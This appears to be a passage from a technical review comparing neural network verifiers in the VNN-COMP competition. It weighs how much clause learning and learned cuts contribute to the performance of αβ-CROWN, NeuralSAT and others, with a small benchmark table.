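The annual VNN-COMP competition compares whole verifiers. According to Duong and colleagues, the four best in 2022 were αβ-CROWN, MN-BaB, VeriNet and nnenum. They attribute this success to features the four share, listing symbolic bounds, splitting on neurons and shortcuts for easy problems, but not clause learning. Marabou, which didn't learn clauses either, came second in 2023. The 2024 winner was αβ-CROWN, the verifier that BICCOS is part of. In its developers' own tests on competition benchmarks, NeuralSAT came second to αβ-CROWN, even though the prototype had no shortcuts for easy problems.

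It would be a mistake to credit αβ-CROWN's lead to learning. Zhou and colleagues list results for two of the 2024 benchmarks, with PyRAT's figures taken from the competition report:

| Benchmark | PyRAT | αβ-CROWN without learned cuts | αβ-CROWN with learned cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| cifar100 | 67 | 119 | 125 |
| tinyimagenet | 48 | 135 | 140 |

Adding learned cuts to αβ-CROWN increased its lead over PyRAT from 52 to 58 proved instances on cifar100. On tinyimagenet, its lead with learned cuts was 92 instances, of which learning accounts for 5. Differences in hardware, bounding and branching may explain some of the rest.

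Two verifiers that both learn clauses can also differ widely in how many queries they solve. Isac and colleagues found that NeuralSAT solved all 180 ACAS Xu queries, while PICID solved 137 on one thread and 155 on 16 cores. They attribute NeuralSAT's advantage to fast approximate methods, which PICID leaves out because detailed proofs are hard to produce for them. NeuralSAT's lead of 43 queries over single-threaded PICID is almost three times PICID's lead of 15 over the proof-writing version of Marabou.

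The time limit also affects rankings. Zhou and colleagues note that if it is too short, the search may end before the cuts have saved as much time as it took to find them. Switching learning off could therefore raise a verifier's rank under a short limit but lower it under a longer one.
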